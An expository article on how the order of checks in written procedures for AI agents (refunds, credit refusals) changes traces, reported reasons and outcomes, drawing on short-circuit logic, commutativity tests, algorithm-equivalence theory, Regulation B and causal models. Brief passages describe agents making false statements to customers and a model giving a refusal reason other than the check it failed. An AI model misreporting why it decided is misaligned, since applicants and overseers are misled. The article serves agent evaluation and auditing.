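# Running a procedure's checks out of order: when the sequence changes what an AI system does

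## One refund procedure run in two orders

A written decision procedure usually lists conditions to check and the action to take if they hold. Companies now give such procedures to AI agents, which use a language model to read a request, call software tools (for example, to look up an order or pay out money) and write the reply. The agent receives the procedure as text, and the software often doesn't force it to follow the steps in order.

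Suppose a shop's manual lists three steps for a refund: verify the customer's identity, confirm that the purchase is at most 30 days old, and issue the refund. The shop's agent does all three but checks the date before verifying identity.

Manuals of this kind exist. *τ²-Bench* (2025) is a set of simulated customer-service conversations for testing agents, and its retail policy has the agent authenticate the user at the start, even a user who has already supplied a user ID. Only then may the agent give out information about orders. Mismatches between the written order and the running order exist too. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated refund desk whose written procedure begins with verifying the customer. The desk's eligibility tool, however, works through a fixed chain of tests in which the refund window comes before identity. (The two identity tests differ a little: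 the opening step looks the customer up, while the chain compares the customer with the owner of the order.)

### The two runs side by side

Verifying identity and confirming the date are both checks, steps that each test one condition and return pass or fail. The verdict is the final decision the checks lead to, here refund or refuse. The reported reason is a failed check that the agent names to the customer when it refuses.

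The agent also stops once the outcome is settled. If the date check fails, there will be no refund whatever the identity check returns, so the agent does not run it. Programmers call this short-circuit evaluation. *Short-circuit logic* (2010), a study of the logical laws behind the practice, defines it as evaluating the second part of a compound condition only if the first part does not settle the value of the whole.

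A side effect is any change that a check makes beyond returning its result, such as locking an account after a wrong PIN. The trace is the recorded sequence of the agent's actions and their results. For a customer who passes both checks, it might be "date, pass; identity, pass; refund issued". Real traces are longer. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes traces of dozens of steps, with intermediate plans and decisions among the tool calls.

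Two checks with two possible results each give four kinds of customer.

| Identity | Date | Verdict, either order | Checks run, identity first | Checks run, date first | Reported reason, identity first | Reported reason, date first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | refund | identity, date | date, identity | none | none |
| pass | fail | refuse | identity, date | date | date | date |
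| fail | pass | refuse | identity | date, identity | identity | identity |
| fail | fail | refuse | identity | date | identity | date |

One column is enough for the verdict because it is the same in either order. The agent refuses at the first check that fails and refunds if none fails. If I means "identity passes" and D means "date passes", the refund goes out when I ∧ D is true, and I ∧ D is equivalent to D ∧ I.

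The two orders run different sets of checks whenever at least one check fails. If the customer is verified but the purchase is old, the manual's order runs two checks and the agent's order runs one. If the customer is unverified but the purchase is recent, the manual's order runs one check and the agent's runs two. In both cases, the two orders report the same reason because only one check fails. If both checks fail, each order stops after its first check and reports that failure, so the reported reasons differ. If both checks pass, both orders run both checks and issue the refund, and only the trace shows which check came first.

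With two checks, only one of the four possible patterns of pass and fail is a double failure, but multiple failures make up most of the patterns in longer procedures. Five checks have 32 patterns, of which one has no failure, five have a single failure, and 26 have two or more. In those 26, running the checks in reverse order gives a different reason from running them in the written order. These counts don't show how often customers' requests produce each pattern.

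Programming language designers have faced the same problem. *A semantics for imprecise exceptions* (Peyton Jones, Reid and colleagues, 1999) considers an addition in which both halves fail, one by dividing by zero and the other with an error raised deliberately by the programmer. Addition should give the same result whichever half the computer evaluates first, but when both halves fail, the order determines which error appears. The paper rejects fixing the order in the language definition because that would rule out many useful rearrangements of a program. It instead defines the result as the set of both errors, and the running program reports whichever it encounters.

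The shop has similar options. It can insist on the manual's order or accept "some failed check" as an adequate reason. It could also ask for the full list of failed checks, but the agent would then have to run the second check even after the first had determined the outcome, which loses the saving from short-circuit evaluation.

Whether "some failed check" is adequate depends on who is asking. A caller who fails both checks has not shown that the account is theirs. In the manual's order, that is all they learn. In the agent's order, they learn that the purchase, which may well be somebody else's, is more than 30 days old. The policy in *τ²-Bench* lets the agent give order information only to a user it has authenticated. So two refusals with the same verdict can differ in whether they comply with the manual.

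The table also treats all refusals as the same. Suppose the shop referred customers who failed the identity check to a fraud team and offered a voucher to those who missed the refund deadline. A customer who failed both checks would get either a fraud inquiry or a voucher, depending on which check ran first. The order would then change what the agent does as well as what it reports.

### The claim and its assumptions

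In an intervention, an experimenter sets an intermediate result to a chosen value and observes what follows. Suppose a customer passes both checks, but the experimenter overwrites the date result with "fail" as it comes back. The date-first agent refuses at once and never verifies identity. An agent that follows the manual's order has already verified identity, and refuses one step later. The intervention therefore makes the two agents run different sets of checks, when otherwise both would have run the same ones for this customer.

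With a scripted agent, this adds no information to the table because each altered run reproduces one of the rows with a failure. It is useful when there is no trace to read, for instance when a language model evaluates both conditions inside one computation. Researchers must then compare the model's behaviour with causal models that encode the order. Mohammadi uses a closely related method. He edits one call in a correct run and replays the edited list of calls in a fresh copy of the environment, so every result comes from the environment itself.

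The table suggests that, in general, order matters only when a check fails or someone alters a result. Otherwise, both orders give the same verdict, run the same set of checks, report no reason and leave the same final state. This claim rests on five assumptions.

1. The checks are independent: the result of one does not affect the result of another.
2. Every check is always defined: it returns pass or fail whatever has or has not run before it.
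3. No check has a side effect.
4. Results are stable over time: a check returns the same result early in the run and late.
5. "And" joins the checks: the refund requires all of them to pass.

If all five are granted, there is little left to dispute. *Short-circuit logic* states that without side effects, short-circuit evaluation reduces to ordinary propositional logic, in which "A and B" equals "B and A". *Propositional logic with short-circuit evaluation* (2018) distinguishes the kinds of side effect a check can have in order to set out exactly when two checks can be swapped.

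Some ordinary procedures do not satisfy the assumptions. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in business software, includes a product return that starts with a customer ID and a PIN. The tool that authenticates the customer writes data, so the identity check has a side effect. On Mohammadi's refund desk, the agent fetches the refund policy using an item number that it gets by looking up the order, so a check that needed that policy could not work before the lookup. Stability can also fail, because a purchase can be 30 days old when the agent looks at the date and 31 days old by the time the customer has found the PIN.

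The assumption that checks are joined by "and" doesn't always hold. The policy in *τ²-Bench* lets the agent find the user by email, or by name and zip code. When checks are joined by "or", the agent doesn't run the second if the first passes. The order therefore determines which check a customer who would pass both goes through, even when there is no failure or intervention.

The claim also doesn't count the trace as an outcome. Someone who thinks the manual prescribes the sequence for its own sake will say that the date-first agent departs from the manual every time it refunds a customer. *Agents as Software* (2026), which applies ideas from programming languages to agent reliability, takes a similar position on high-impact actions. It requires the trace to show that the agent discharged the required guards in order, and it is not enough for the facts they test to be true. By that standard,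 a run that passes every check can still be wrong if the checks were done out of order.

### What a tester can see

Many tests of agents score the outcome: the final state of a database, perhaps together with the reply. On that evidence the two refund agents match for every customer except those who fail both checks, and test sets tend to contain few of them. Suppose that each check fails for 5% of customers and that failing one makes a customer no likelier to fail the other. Both checks then fail for one customer in 400. A test set of 100 such customers has about a 22% chance of containing even one whose reply would tell the agents apart, and the tester would need some 1,200 customers to make the chance 95%. (If fraudsters favour old orders, double failures will be commoner than this.)

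A log of which checks ran works much better, because the two orders produce different logs whenever a check fails, which happens for nearly 10% of these customers. A full trace shows the order on the first customer, at least if the agent always uses the same one.

*4.2.1 Equivalence Partitioning* gives the standard software-testing advice to try invalid values one at a time, because when several failures occur together, one can mask the rest. This is a sensible way to find out whether each check works, but a tester who follows it strictly covers every row of the table except the double failure, the only row where the two orders give different replies. Adding more single-failure cases doesn't help, because they still leave out that row. Mohammadi's six refund scenarios have the same gap. One has an expired refund window and another has an order that belongs to a different customer, but none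 combines the two, so the escalation reasons in his data can't show that the chain tests the window before identity.

There is strong evidence that outcome scores hide procedural faults, but most of it concerns cruder faults than checks done in the wrong order. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) re-examined runs by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench, the predecessor of *τ²-Bench*. Between 27% and 78% of the runs scored as successes contained a violation. A language model judged the runs, and the violations include false statements to the customer as well as broken rules, so these figures don't show how often agents reorder their checks.

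Mohammadi examines whether a reply can show any sign of a fault in the steps behind it. He made faulty runs by altering correct ones, and for four of his six fault types the reply stayed word for word the same. A language-model judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the original correct runs just as often, so it was not telling them apart. When the same model saw every step and was instructed to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 correct runs. Mohammadi did not test swapping two checks that both pass. Such a swap would also leave the reply unchanged, so a judge that sees only the request and the reply could do no better at detecting it. Whether a judge that sees the steps would flag the swap is an open question.

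He wrote a rule that requires the procedure's exact sequence and tried it on 47 runs by a real language-model agent, all of which had passed his other rules. It flagged 27 of them for repeated calls and skipped eligibility checks, and he reports no case of two checks being swapped. A rule about order can therefore flag many runs without finding any reordering, so a tester has to read why each run was flagged.

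Some evaluations now test the order of steps separately. Sharma and colleagues extract rules from an agent's instructions, such as verifying identity before changing an account, and check the agent's trace against them. When a task declares an order, *CRM-Agent-Bench* requires the run to follow it, as well as to meet conditions on the reply and the final state. *SOPBench* (2025) adds a graph of the required actions because an agent can reach the right decision by guessing.

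## Rules for when two checks may be swapped

Two checks commute with respect to an outcome if swapping them leaves that outcome unchanged. The shop's identity and date checks commute with respect to the verdict but not the reported reason. A four-row table is enough to establish this for two checks, but five checks can run in 120 orders, so a general rule is useful. Logicians have studied which rewrites of a condition, such as "a and b" into "b and a", preserve which outcomes. Compiler writers have a test based on the data each step reads and writes.

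### Evaluation trees

Jan Bergstra, Alban Ponse and Daan Staudt worked out the logical rules in *Short-circuit logic* and *Propositional logic with short-circuit evaluation*. They represent a condition as an evaluation tree, which shows every way its short-circuit evaluation can go. Each branching point is a check, which leads to the left branch if it passes and the right branch if it fails. Every path ends in "true" or "false", the value of the whole condition.

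In the tree for "a and b", a is at the top. Its right branch ends in "false", because the condition cannot hold once a has failed. Its left branch leads to b, which has "true" on its left and "false" on its right. The tree for "b and a" is the same with a and b swapped, so b is at the top and a appears only where b has passed.

Trees for longer conditions are built from the trees for shorter ones by substitution. The tree for "P and Q" is the tree for P with every "true" replaced by a copy of the tree for Q. For "P or Q", the copies replace every "false" instead. The tree for "not P" is the tree for P with "true" and "false" swapped at the ends. Like a truth table, the tree covers every case, but it also keeps the order of the checks and can contain the same check more than once.

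Each path from the top to an end is one possible trace. If a is the identity check and b is the date check, "a and b" has three traces: both checks pass, the identity check passes and the date check fails, or the identity check fails and the date check doesn't run.

### Three standards of sameness

In free short-circuit logic, two conditions are equal only if their trees are identical, so "a and a" differs from "a" because its tree has a second a below the first. This matters when a check can return a different result the second time. Ponse and Staudt (2017), in *An independent axiomatisation for free short-circuit logic*, give the example of a pedestrian who looks left, then right, then left again before crossing. The road to the left may be clear at the first look and not at the last, so dropping the last look would change the procedure.

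A small Perl program in *Short-circuit logic* shows that swapping two checks can change the result when they have side effects. Let A be a step that adds 1 to a variable x and passes if the new value is not zero. Suppose x starts at 0 and the condition is "(A and not A) or x = 2". A raises x to 1 and passes, then "not A" raises x to 2 and fails. The test x = 2 passes, so the condition is true. If the checks are swapped to give "(not A and A) or x = 2", and x again starts at 0, "not A" raises x to 1 and fails, which ends the "and" early. The test x = 2 then fails, so the condition is false. The part in brackets is false in both cases, but the overall result changes because the first order runs A twice and the second runs it once.

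Free logic still allows some rewriting. Brackets can be moved, so "(a and b) and c" equals "a and (b and c)". Less obviously, "a and false" equals "(not a) and false", because each runs a once, with whatever side effects a has, and then comes out false.

Memorizing short-circuit logic assumes that a check keeps its first result for the rest of the evaluation. We get the memorizing tree by working down the ordinary tree, deleting any check that has already occurred on the path and continuing along the branch that matches its first result. This reduces "a and a" to "a", and "a and (b and a)" to "a and b". But "a and b" still differs from "b and a", because different checks can run in the two orders, as at the refund desk.

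Static short-circuit logic adds the law that "a and b" equals "b and a". Evaluation still stops early, but conditions are compared only by their truth values, as in ordinary propositional logic. Static logic therefore also treats "a and false" as equal to "false", although evaluating "a and false" runs a check whose result cannot matter.

| Two conditions | Static | Memorizing | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
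| "a and b"; "b and a" | equal | different | different |
| "a and false"; "false" | equal | different | different |
| "a and a"; "a" | equal | equal | different |
| "a and (b and a)"; "a and b" | equal | equal | different |
| "(a and b) and c"; "a and (b and c)" | equal | equal | equal |

The standards get stricter from static to memorizing to free logic, but for different reasons. Static and memorizing logic both assume that running one check does not alter the result of another. Static logic compares only the verdicts, while memorizing logic also compares how the evaluation reached them. Free logic drops the assumption. A team that knows its checks don't interfere can therefore choose between static and memorizing logic according to whether it cares only about the verdict or also about how it was reached. It loses that choice if its checks do interfere, because static logic could then give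 the wrong verdict.

None of the three logics matches the standard "the same set of checks runs". Suppose a promotion is open to customers who hold exactly one of two vouchers. Any procedure must check both vouchers every time, so swapping the checks never changes which ones run. Memorizing logic still treats the two orders as different, because a different check is at the top of the tree. A standard based on the reported reason doesn't fit neatly either, because a tree's ends carry only "true" or "false" and anyone who wants the reason has to recover it from the path.

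### What each check reads and writes

The logics show what follows if checks don't interfere, but somebody still has to find out whether two actual checks do. The usual test looks at the data each step reads and writes. Two steps conflict in any of three cases:

- The later step reads something that the earlier one writes (read after write). An order lookup needs the customer number that the identity check has just stored.
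- The later step writes something that the earlier one reads (write after read). One step reads how many refunds the customer has had this year, and the next adds one to that number.
- Both steps write the same thing (write after write), so the second overwrites the first.

Two steps are independent, and can run in either order, if neither writes data that the other reads or writes. Both may read the same data, such as an order number, since reading changes nothing. In symbols, in(a) is the set of data that step a reads, and out(a) is the set that it writes. Steps a and b are independent when out(a) has nothing in common with in(b) or out(b), and out(b) has nothing in common with in(a).

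The test goes back to A. J. Bernstein's 1966 article *Analysis of programs for parallel processing*, which dealt with programs in general. *FAOPs* (Shanghooshabad, 2026) applies it to the written procedures that companies give to AI agents. A Functional Agent Operating Procedure (FAOP) is such a procedure in a form that a compiler can check. The agent carries a record of named fields from step to step, and each step declares which fields it reads and which it writes.

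To prove that independent steps commute, suppose a runs first and adds its outputs to the record. Since b reads none of those fields, it gets the same inputs as if it had run first, and so produces the same outputs. The same reasoning applies to a when b runs first. Because the two steps write to different fields, the record ends up the same in both cases.

For a longer procedure, the compiler draws an arrow from each step to every later step that conflicts with it. It may swap two steps, or run them at the same time, if no chain of arrows leads from one to the other. The worked example in Shanghooshabad is a monthly bank statement. One step fetches the transactions, another fetches the accrued interest, and a third computes the balance from both. The compiler can run the two fetches at the same time, but it must run the balance step after both have finished.

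This reordering has a condition that the declared fields cannot express. Both fetches read the bank's ledger, which lies outside the record. If a payment arrives between them, only the later result will include it, so swapping the fetches changes which result includes the payment. Shanghooshabad therefore also requires both steps to have read-only access to the same snapshot of the ledger, or to a fixed version for the statement period. Without such a guarantee, the compiler keeps the written order.

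The declarations also have to be accurate. If a PIN check locks the account after several wrong attempts but declares only its pass-or-fail result, the compiler will treat it as independent of a check that the account is unlocked, even though the PIN check can change that check's result. The compiler can also miss a conflict when two checks use different names for the same data.

Some steps, such as a call to a language model, give results that vary from run to run. The proof also assumes that each such result can be fixed once and stays the same wherever the step falls in the sequence. That is reasonable for a model that sees only the declared fields, but much less so for an agent that rereads the whole conversation, including the results of earlier checks, before each judgement.

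The test sometimes rules out a harmless swap. If one step adds 1 to a counter and another adds 5, the total is the same in either order, but the steps conflict in all three ways because both read and write the counter. Shanghooshabad writes that two steps may be reordered "exactly when" neither depends on the other through a chain of conflicts. This independence is sufficient for a safe swap, but the counter example shows that it isn't necessary.

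No perfect test exists. *When are two algorithms the same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) points out that the C language can leave the compiler to choose the order in which it evaluates parts of an expression. Whether that choice matters is undecidable in general, which means that no algorithm can answer correctly for every program. A practical test must therefore sometimes give a wrong answer or no answer. When the read/write test gives no answer, the checks stay in their original order.

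### Errors, guardrails and early stopping

The commutativity law in *FAOPs* does not cover steps that crash. It treats two sequences as equivalent if they turn every starting record into the same final record, and it assumes that every step produces the outputs it declares. A check that returns "fail" still meets this assumption, unlike a step that crashes. The software that runs the procedure verifies the outputs during the run, but the law does not describe what a run leaves behind when one is missing.

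Guardrails are rules that a step must respect, such as not revealing sensitive account data in a summary. The compiler in *FAOPs* records which guardrails apply to each call, and separate checks enforce them while the procedure runs. The commutativity law does not account for a guardrail that stops a step halfway through the sequence.

Suppose one step sends the customer a confirmation email and another fetches a delivery estimate, and neither writes a field that the other reads or writes. If the fetch crashes or a guardrail blocks it, the customer gets the email only if the email step ran first. The steps are independent by the read/write test, and the law that independent steps can be swapped is still correct, but it doesn't cover runs in which a step fails to finish.

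The law also does not directly cover the short-circuit refund procedure, because a sequence in an FAOP runs all its steps. A failed identity check writes "fail" into the record, and the date check still runs. A later branch can read both results and decide on the refund. The law permits swapping the checks in this version, and the swap changes neither the verdict nor which checks run.

In the short-circuit version, the date check is inside a branch that the agent enters only if the identity check passes. Swapping the checks would mean taking the date check out of the branch and putting the identity check in. No law in the paper allows this, and a sound set of laws could not, because the results differ. For a customer who fails only the identity check, the original order records no date result, while the swapped order records a "pass". So the compiler may reorder checks in procedures that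 run them all, but a shop that wants to skip unnecessary checks needs a separate argument for reordering them.

Shanghooshabad presents the work as theory and leaves a full empirical study for later. There are no figures yet on how often real agent procedures contain steps that the compiler could reorder, or how often their declarations are wrong.

### A check that has no answer

A guarded check is defined only if an earlier check has passed. *Short-circuit logic* opens with a standard programming example, the condition that b is not zero and a/b is greater than 18.5. If b is zero, short-circuit evaluation stops after the first part and skips the division. If the parts are swapped, the program tries to divide by zero.

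The shop might have two checks of this sort: "the order exists" and "the order is under 30 days old". Suppose a customer types an order number that doesn't match any order. If the agent follows the written sequence, the first check fails and the agent refuses, explaining that there is no such order. If it checks the age first, it asks for the date of an order that doesn't exist, so the check is neither true nor false and the tool returns an error. The procedure then reaches no verdict, when the customer should have received a refusal.

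The result depends on how the tool handles a missing order. If it returns "fail", the agent refuses whichever check runs first, but after the swap it falsely tells the customer that the order is too old. If the tool returns "pass", the existence check runs next and fails, so the agent refuses for the right reason. This second design is fragile, though, because if someone later removes the existence check as redundant, the shop will start refunding orders that never existed.

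Neither check in this example has a side effect. Bergstra, Ponse and Staudt likewise treat the division example as separate from side effects. Their logics assume that every check returns true or false, so an evaluation tree for the shop's case would need a third branch at the age check, for "no answer". The trees for the two orders would then differ in their outcomes as well as in the order of their checks, so they would not be equal even under the loosest standard, which requires only the same verdict.

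The read/write test can miss this problem. Suppose both checks read the order number and each writes its result to its own field. They don't conflict, so the compiler may swap them in a sequence. This doesn't contradict the law, which assumes that the age check always produces a result, but that assumption is false for a missing order.

A procedure writer can make the dependence visible with a branch that fetches the order's date and checks its age if the order exists, and otherwise refuses. The compiler has no law for moving a step out of one side of a branch, so both steps stay behind the existence check. The compiler also catches some mistakes by human editors. Shanghooshabad adopts a rule from languages such as Java, under which a step may read a field only if every path leading to that step has filled it in. If the date is fetched only inside the "order exists" branch, the compiler rejects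 an age check placed before the branch.

### Whether "the same procedure" has one right standard

Under each of these rules, two procedures count as the same in some respect. People who ask whether a reordered run "really" follows the manual may want a single standard for when two procedures are the same.

In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn distinguished two kinds of equivalence. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same output for every input, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm, carried out with the same basic operations. He wanted to know when a computer program explains how a person thinks, which requires more than matching answers. A program that models mental arithmetic should also be slower or less accurate on the sums that people find hard. The shop's two orders for its refund checks are weakly equivalent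 if the output is only the verdict, but they are not strongly equivalent if the order of the checks is part of the algorithm.

Strong equivalence depends on what counts as "the same algorithm". The logician Richard Shore once listed defining this precisely among problems that were "probably pie-in-the-sky". He wanted an equivalence relation that holds when two programs express the same algorithm, not merely when they compute the same function. Blass and colleagues argue that no such relation exists.

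Blass and colleagues give the example of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which can use either division with remainder or repeated subtraction of the smaller number. People can reasonably disagree about whether these are the same algorithm. The answer seems to depend on the level of detail, because a very low-level machine might carry out division by repeated subtraction, and then the two versions no longer differ. They add that the answer can also depend on what people want the algorithm for.

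They also argue that small changes, each too slight to make a new algorithm, can add up to a clearly different one. For example, a list of ten independent checks can be reversed by 45 swaps of neighbouring checks. Anyone who thinks that one such swap leaves the procedure the same, and that sameness carries over from each version to the next, has to accept that the reversed list is the same procedure too. This is no problem if "the same" means only "gives the same verdict", because the verdict doesn't change in any of the 45 swaps. But it is awkward for anyone relying on an intuition that small departures are fine and large ones are not.

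In the example closest to the refund desk, one program follows a decision tree through six yes-or-no questions and then reads off an answer, looking up seven values in all. A second program looks up the answers to all 63 questions in the tree before it decides. Both produce the same output in what the formal model counts as one step. Blass and colleagues say that, described this way, the two programs define the same algorithm. They don't dismiss the extra work, but anyone who wants to count it should add variables to the state that record which questions the program has used. The two programs then differ.

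The same approach works for the refund desk. If the state contains only the customer's details and the verdict, the two orders are the same. If it also records which checks have run, they differ whenever a check fails, and if it records the sequence, they always differ. People who disagree about whether the orders are the same can instead discuss what to record, in terms of cost, privacy or audit.

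Several researchers have nevertheless looked for a definition. Noson Yanofsky, whose work Blass and colleagues discuss, listed cases in which two programs from a restricted class should count as the same. He doubted that his list was complete and called the matter "really a subjective decision". *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) proposes defining an algorithm as a set of execution traces. Under that definition, two differently written programs that return a true-or-false input unchanged express the same algorithm. The definition gives a definite answer once everyone agrees on what goes into a trace, but the argument about the refund desk started with a disagreement over what to include.

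*When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), which shares its main title with the earlier paper, approaches the question through a metric, a measure of distance. This suits the ten checks. If distance is the number of neighbour swaps, a procedure with one swap is at distance 1 from the original and the reversed list is at distance 45, so nobody needs to find the swap at which one procedure turns into another. A shop deciding whether a run complied must still choose how much distance to tolerate, and the number of swaps doesn't show whether one of them moved a guarded check ahead of its guard.

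The definition in *Interactive Small-Step Algorithms I* (2007) may be the most useful for AI agents, because it covers algorithms that query the outside world while they run. Two such algorithms are equivalent only if they issue the same queries, succeed or fail in the same cases, and make the same changes to the state. An agent's tool calls are queries in this sense. If one refund agent asks about identity first and another asks about the date first, their first queries differ, so the agents are not equivalent, even for a customer who will pass both checks.

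Pylyshyn could reply to Blass and colleagues that strong equivalence becomes definite once the basic operations are fixed. He held that the basic operations of a human mind have to be identified by experiment. A refund manual has no hidden basic operations for an experiment to find. Its writer can say whether "verify identity, then confirm the date" prescribes a sequence or merely lists two requirements. If the writer never considered the question, there may be no answer until somebody decides.

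## Credit refusals: which failed check is reported

A US lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its reasons or explain how to get them, and the order of its checks can determine which reasons it gives. Suppose an automated lender runs two checks and stops at the first failure. The bankruptcy check fails anyone who went bankrupt in the past seven years. The income check requires $45,000 a year for a $20,000 loan, or $30,000 a year for a $10,000 loan. An applicant who earns $38,000 a year and went bankrupt three years ago asks for $20,000. She fails both checks, so the lender refuses her whichever it runs first, and it gives only that failure as its reason.

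### Two letters, two plans

If the letter gives income as the reason, the quickest remedy is to ask for less. Her salary is enough for a $10,000 loan, so she can reapply the same week. If the reason is the bankruptcy, she can only wait four years or try a lender with a looser rule.

| First check | Reason in the letter | What she does | Result when she reapplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | income too low for the amount | asks for $10,000 the same week | refused for bankruptcy |
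| Bankruptcy | recent bankruptcy | waits four years, asks for $20,000 on the same salary | refused for income |

Each letter accurately states a reason for the refusal. But the lender approves a loan only if every check passes, so fixing one problem isn't enough if another remains. If she had known about both failures, she could have planned to wait four years and then ask for less, or immediately looked for a lender that accepts a past bankruptcy and makes smaller loans.

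She could learn more from the letter if she knew the order of the checks. If the lender always checks for bankruptcy first, a letter that gives income as the reason means she passed the bankruptcy check, and asking for less will work. If the lender checks income first, the same letter doesn't show whether she would pass the bankruptcy check, so asking for less might not work.

The order also affects whether she discovers mistakes. Suppose the bankruptcy in her credit file belongs to someone with a similar name. A letter naming the bankruptcy would prompt her to get the file corrected, but if the letter named her income instead, the false record would still be there when she applied for the smaller loan.

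### What Regulation B requires

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is responsible for Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's ban on discrimination in lending. The regulation's rule on refusals, *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. A lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to request them. The lender must indicate the "principal reason(s)", and citing internal standards or a failure to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

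The official commentary, in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, is more detailed. Four of its provisions bear on the order of checks:

- The stated reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered.
- Some lenders combine a credit score with a person's judgement. Their reasons must come from the part that the applicant failed. If she passes the scoring and a person then turns her down, the reasons come from that person's review, even if the score used the same factors. If a borderline score leads to a review and then a refusal, they come from both parts.
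- A lender that refuses because of an automatic-denial factor, one that rules an applicant out by itself, must disclose that specific factor. A declared bankruptcy is one of the commentary's own examples.
- There is no required number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender need not explain how a factor counted against her.

Both orders in the example can comply. If the bankruptcy check runs first, the lender has to name the bankruptcy and can't add income, which it never considered. If the income check runs first, the lender names income, and the automatic-denial rule probably doesn't apply because the lender refused before it looked for a bankruptcy. These provisions require the letter to reflect what the lender did, but they don't prescribe an order for the checks. A lender could run a less sensitive check first to keep an awkward one out of its letters,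 and each letter would still be accurate.

In one situation, the commentary does override the order of the checks. Suppose the applicant declares her bankruptcy on the form but forgets to attach proof of income, and the lender checks for missing documents first. The lender may write to ask for the document. If it refuses her instead, it can't give "incomplete application" as the reason when the application already contains enough information for a decision. A declared bankruptcy that rules her out would seem to be enough, so the lender would have to name the bankruptcy, even though it noticed the missing proof of income first.

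An AI agent adds a further risk, because the same language model may run the checks and write the letter. It might refuse the application at the income check but, having access to the whole file, give the bankruptcy as the reason. The letter would then misstate why the application was refused, even though the bankruptcy is real. A lender can guard against this by taking the reason from the trace instead of asking the model for one afterwards. This works less well if the model reads the whole application before recording any result, because the bankruptcy may then have influenced a decision recorded in the trace as based on income.

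### The rules for December 2026

Unless they change after early October, these notice requirements will still apply in December 2026. The CFPB amended Regulation B twice in the spring of 2026, but its summaries of the amendments mention no change to refusal notices.

According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule of April 22 ended liability under the regulation for neutral-looking practices that disproportionately harm a protected group. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The official summary in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* lists the same three subjects. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, says the rule took effect on July 21, 2026. *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Ballard Spahr, reported in August that a court challenge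 to the rule was proceeding.

The May 1 rule is easier to misread because it removed "denial-reason data". The phrase means data that lenders had to collect and report about small-business applications, not the reasons in a letter to an applicant.

The CFPB had also issued two circulars on AI and credit refusals. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) says that a lender using a complex algorithm must still give reasons for its decisions. Circular 2023-03, printed in the Federal Register (2024), says that if the CFPB's sample form doesn't list the true reason, ticking the nearest one is not enough. For example, if an algorithm turned somebody down because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not do.

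The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on May 12, 2025. The Federal Register notice (2025) withdrew them along with dozens of other documents, without criticising either one individually. It gave three general grounds: the CFPB now wanted guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, it was cutting back its enforcement, and nobody's reliance on the old guidance was enough reason to keep it. The notice described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

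The withdrawal changed little law, because the circulars never imposed legal requirements of their own. The 2023 circular took its main points from Regulation B's commentary, including the rule against ticking the nearest reason, and the withdrawal notice covers only guidance. The CFPB is now less likely to act against a lender whose letters are vague, but state attorneys general and other federal regulators can still enforce the law.

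Colorado will require more from January 1, when banks will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and give them a way to correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). The order of checks could affect what customers see. If "used" covers only what the system consulted before it stopped, a customer refused on income before the system checked for bankruptcies would not see the mistaken bankruptcy in her file.

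### Which failure caused the refusal

The commentary's automatic-denial rule applies when a lender refuses "because of" such a factor. If the lender runs both checks and the applicant fails both, it isn't obvious whether the lender refused because of the bankruptcy, the income, or both.

Under the common "but for" test, something caused an outcome only if the outcome would not have happened without it. This applicant would have been refused because of her income even without the bankruptcy, and because of the bankruptcy even with a higher income. By this test, neither failure caused the refusal, which can't be right, since nothing else was wrong with the application. Philosophers use the term "overdetermination" for cases like this, in which two causes both operate and each is enough for the outcome.

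The test also goes wrong when the lender stops at the first failure. Suppose the bankruptcy check runs first and the applicant fails it. If she had not gone bankrupt, the lender would have run the income check and refused her on that instead. The test therefore doesn't count the bankruptcy as a cause of the refusal, even though it was the only thing the lender had looked at. This is pre-emption, in which one cause produces the outcome and prevents a backup cause from operating.

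Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a test that handles both cases in *Causes and Explanations: A Structural-Model Approach* (2005). It uses a causal model, a set of variables with a rule for how each depends on others. Roughly, a factor is a cause if it meets two conditions:

1. There is some way of holding other variables fixed, possibly at values they didn't really have, so that changing the factor changes the outcome.
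2. If those variables are held fixed in that way and the factor is left alone, the outcome still occurs. It must also still occur if any of the remaining variables are put back to their actual values.

(A further condition removes irrelevant parts from causes made up of several factors.)

Suppose both checks run. Let B mean "recent bankruptcy", N mean "income too low" and R mean "refused". The rule is R = B ∨ N, and all three are true. To test whether B is a cause, hold N at false. R then depends on B alone, so the first condition holds. If B stays true, the applicant is refused whether N is false or true, as it actually is, so the second condition also holds. The bankruptcy is therefore a cause of the refusal, and by the same reasoning so is the low income.

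To model the lender that checks bankruptcy first and stops, we add a variable F, meaning "the income check runs and fails". F is true only if there is no bankruptcy and the income is too low, so F = ¬B ∧ N, and the refusal rule becomes R = B ∨ F. For this applicant F is false, because the income check never ran. To test whether the bankruptcy is a cause of the refusal, we hold F at false and change B. R becomes false when B is false and stays true when B is true, so the bankruptcy is a cause.

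Testing whether the low income is a cause requires holding B at false, since otherwise income makes no difference. Changing N then changes the outcome, so the first condition holds. For the second condition, B stays false, N stays true and F returns to its actual value, false. R is then false, so the condition fails. The low income is therefore not a cause, since it could have led to a refusal only through a failed income check, and no such failure occurred.

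Halpern later revised the definition in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), which allows other variables to be held only at their actual values. The results for this applicant are:

| How the lender runs its checks | "But for" test | Halpern and Pearl (2005) | Halpern (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
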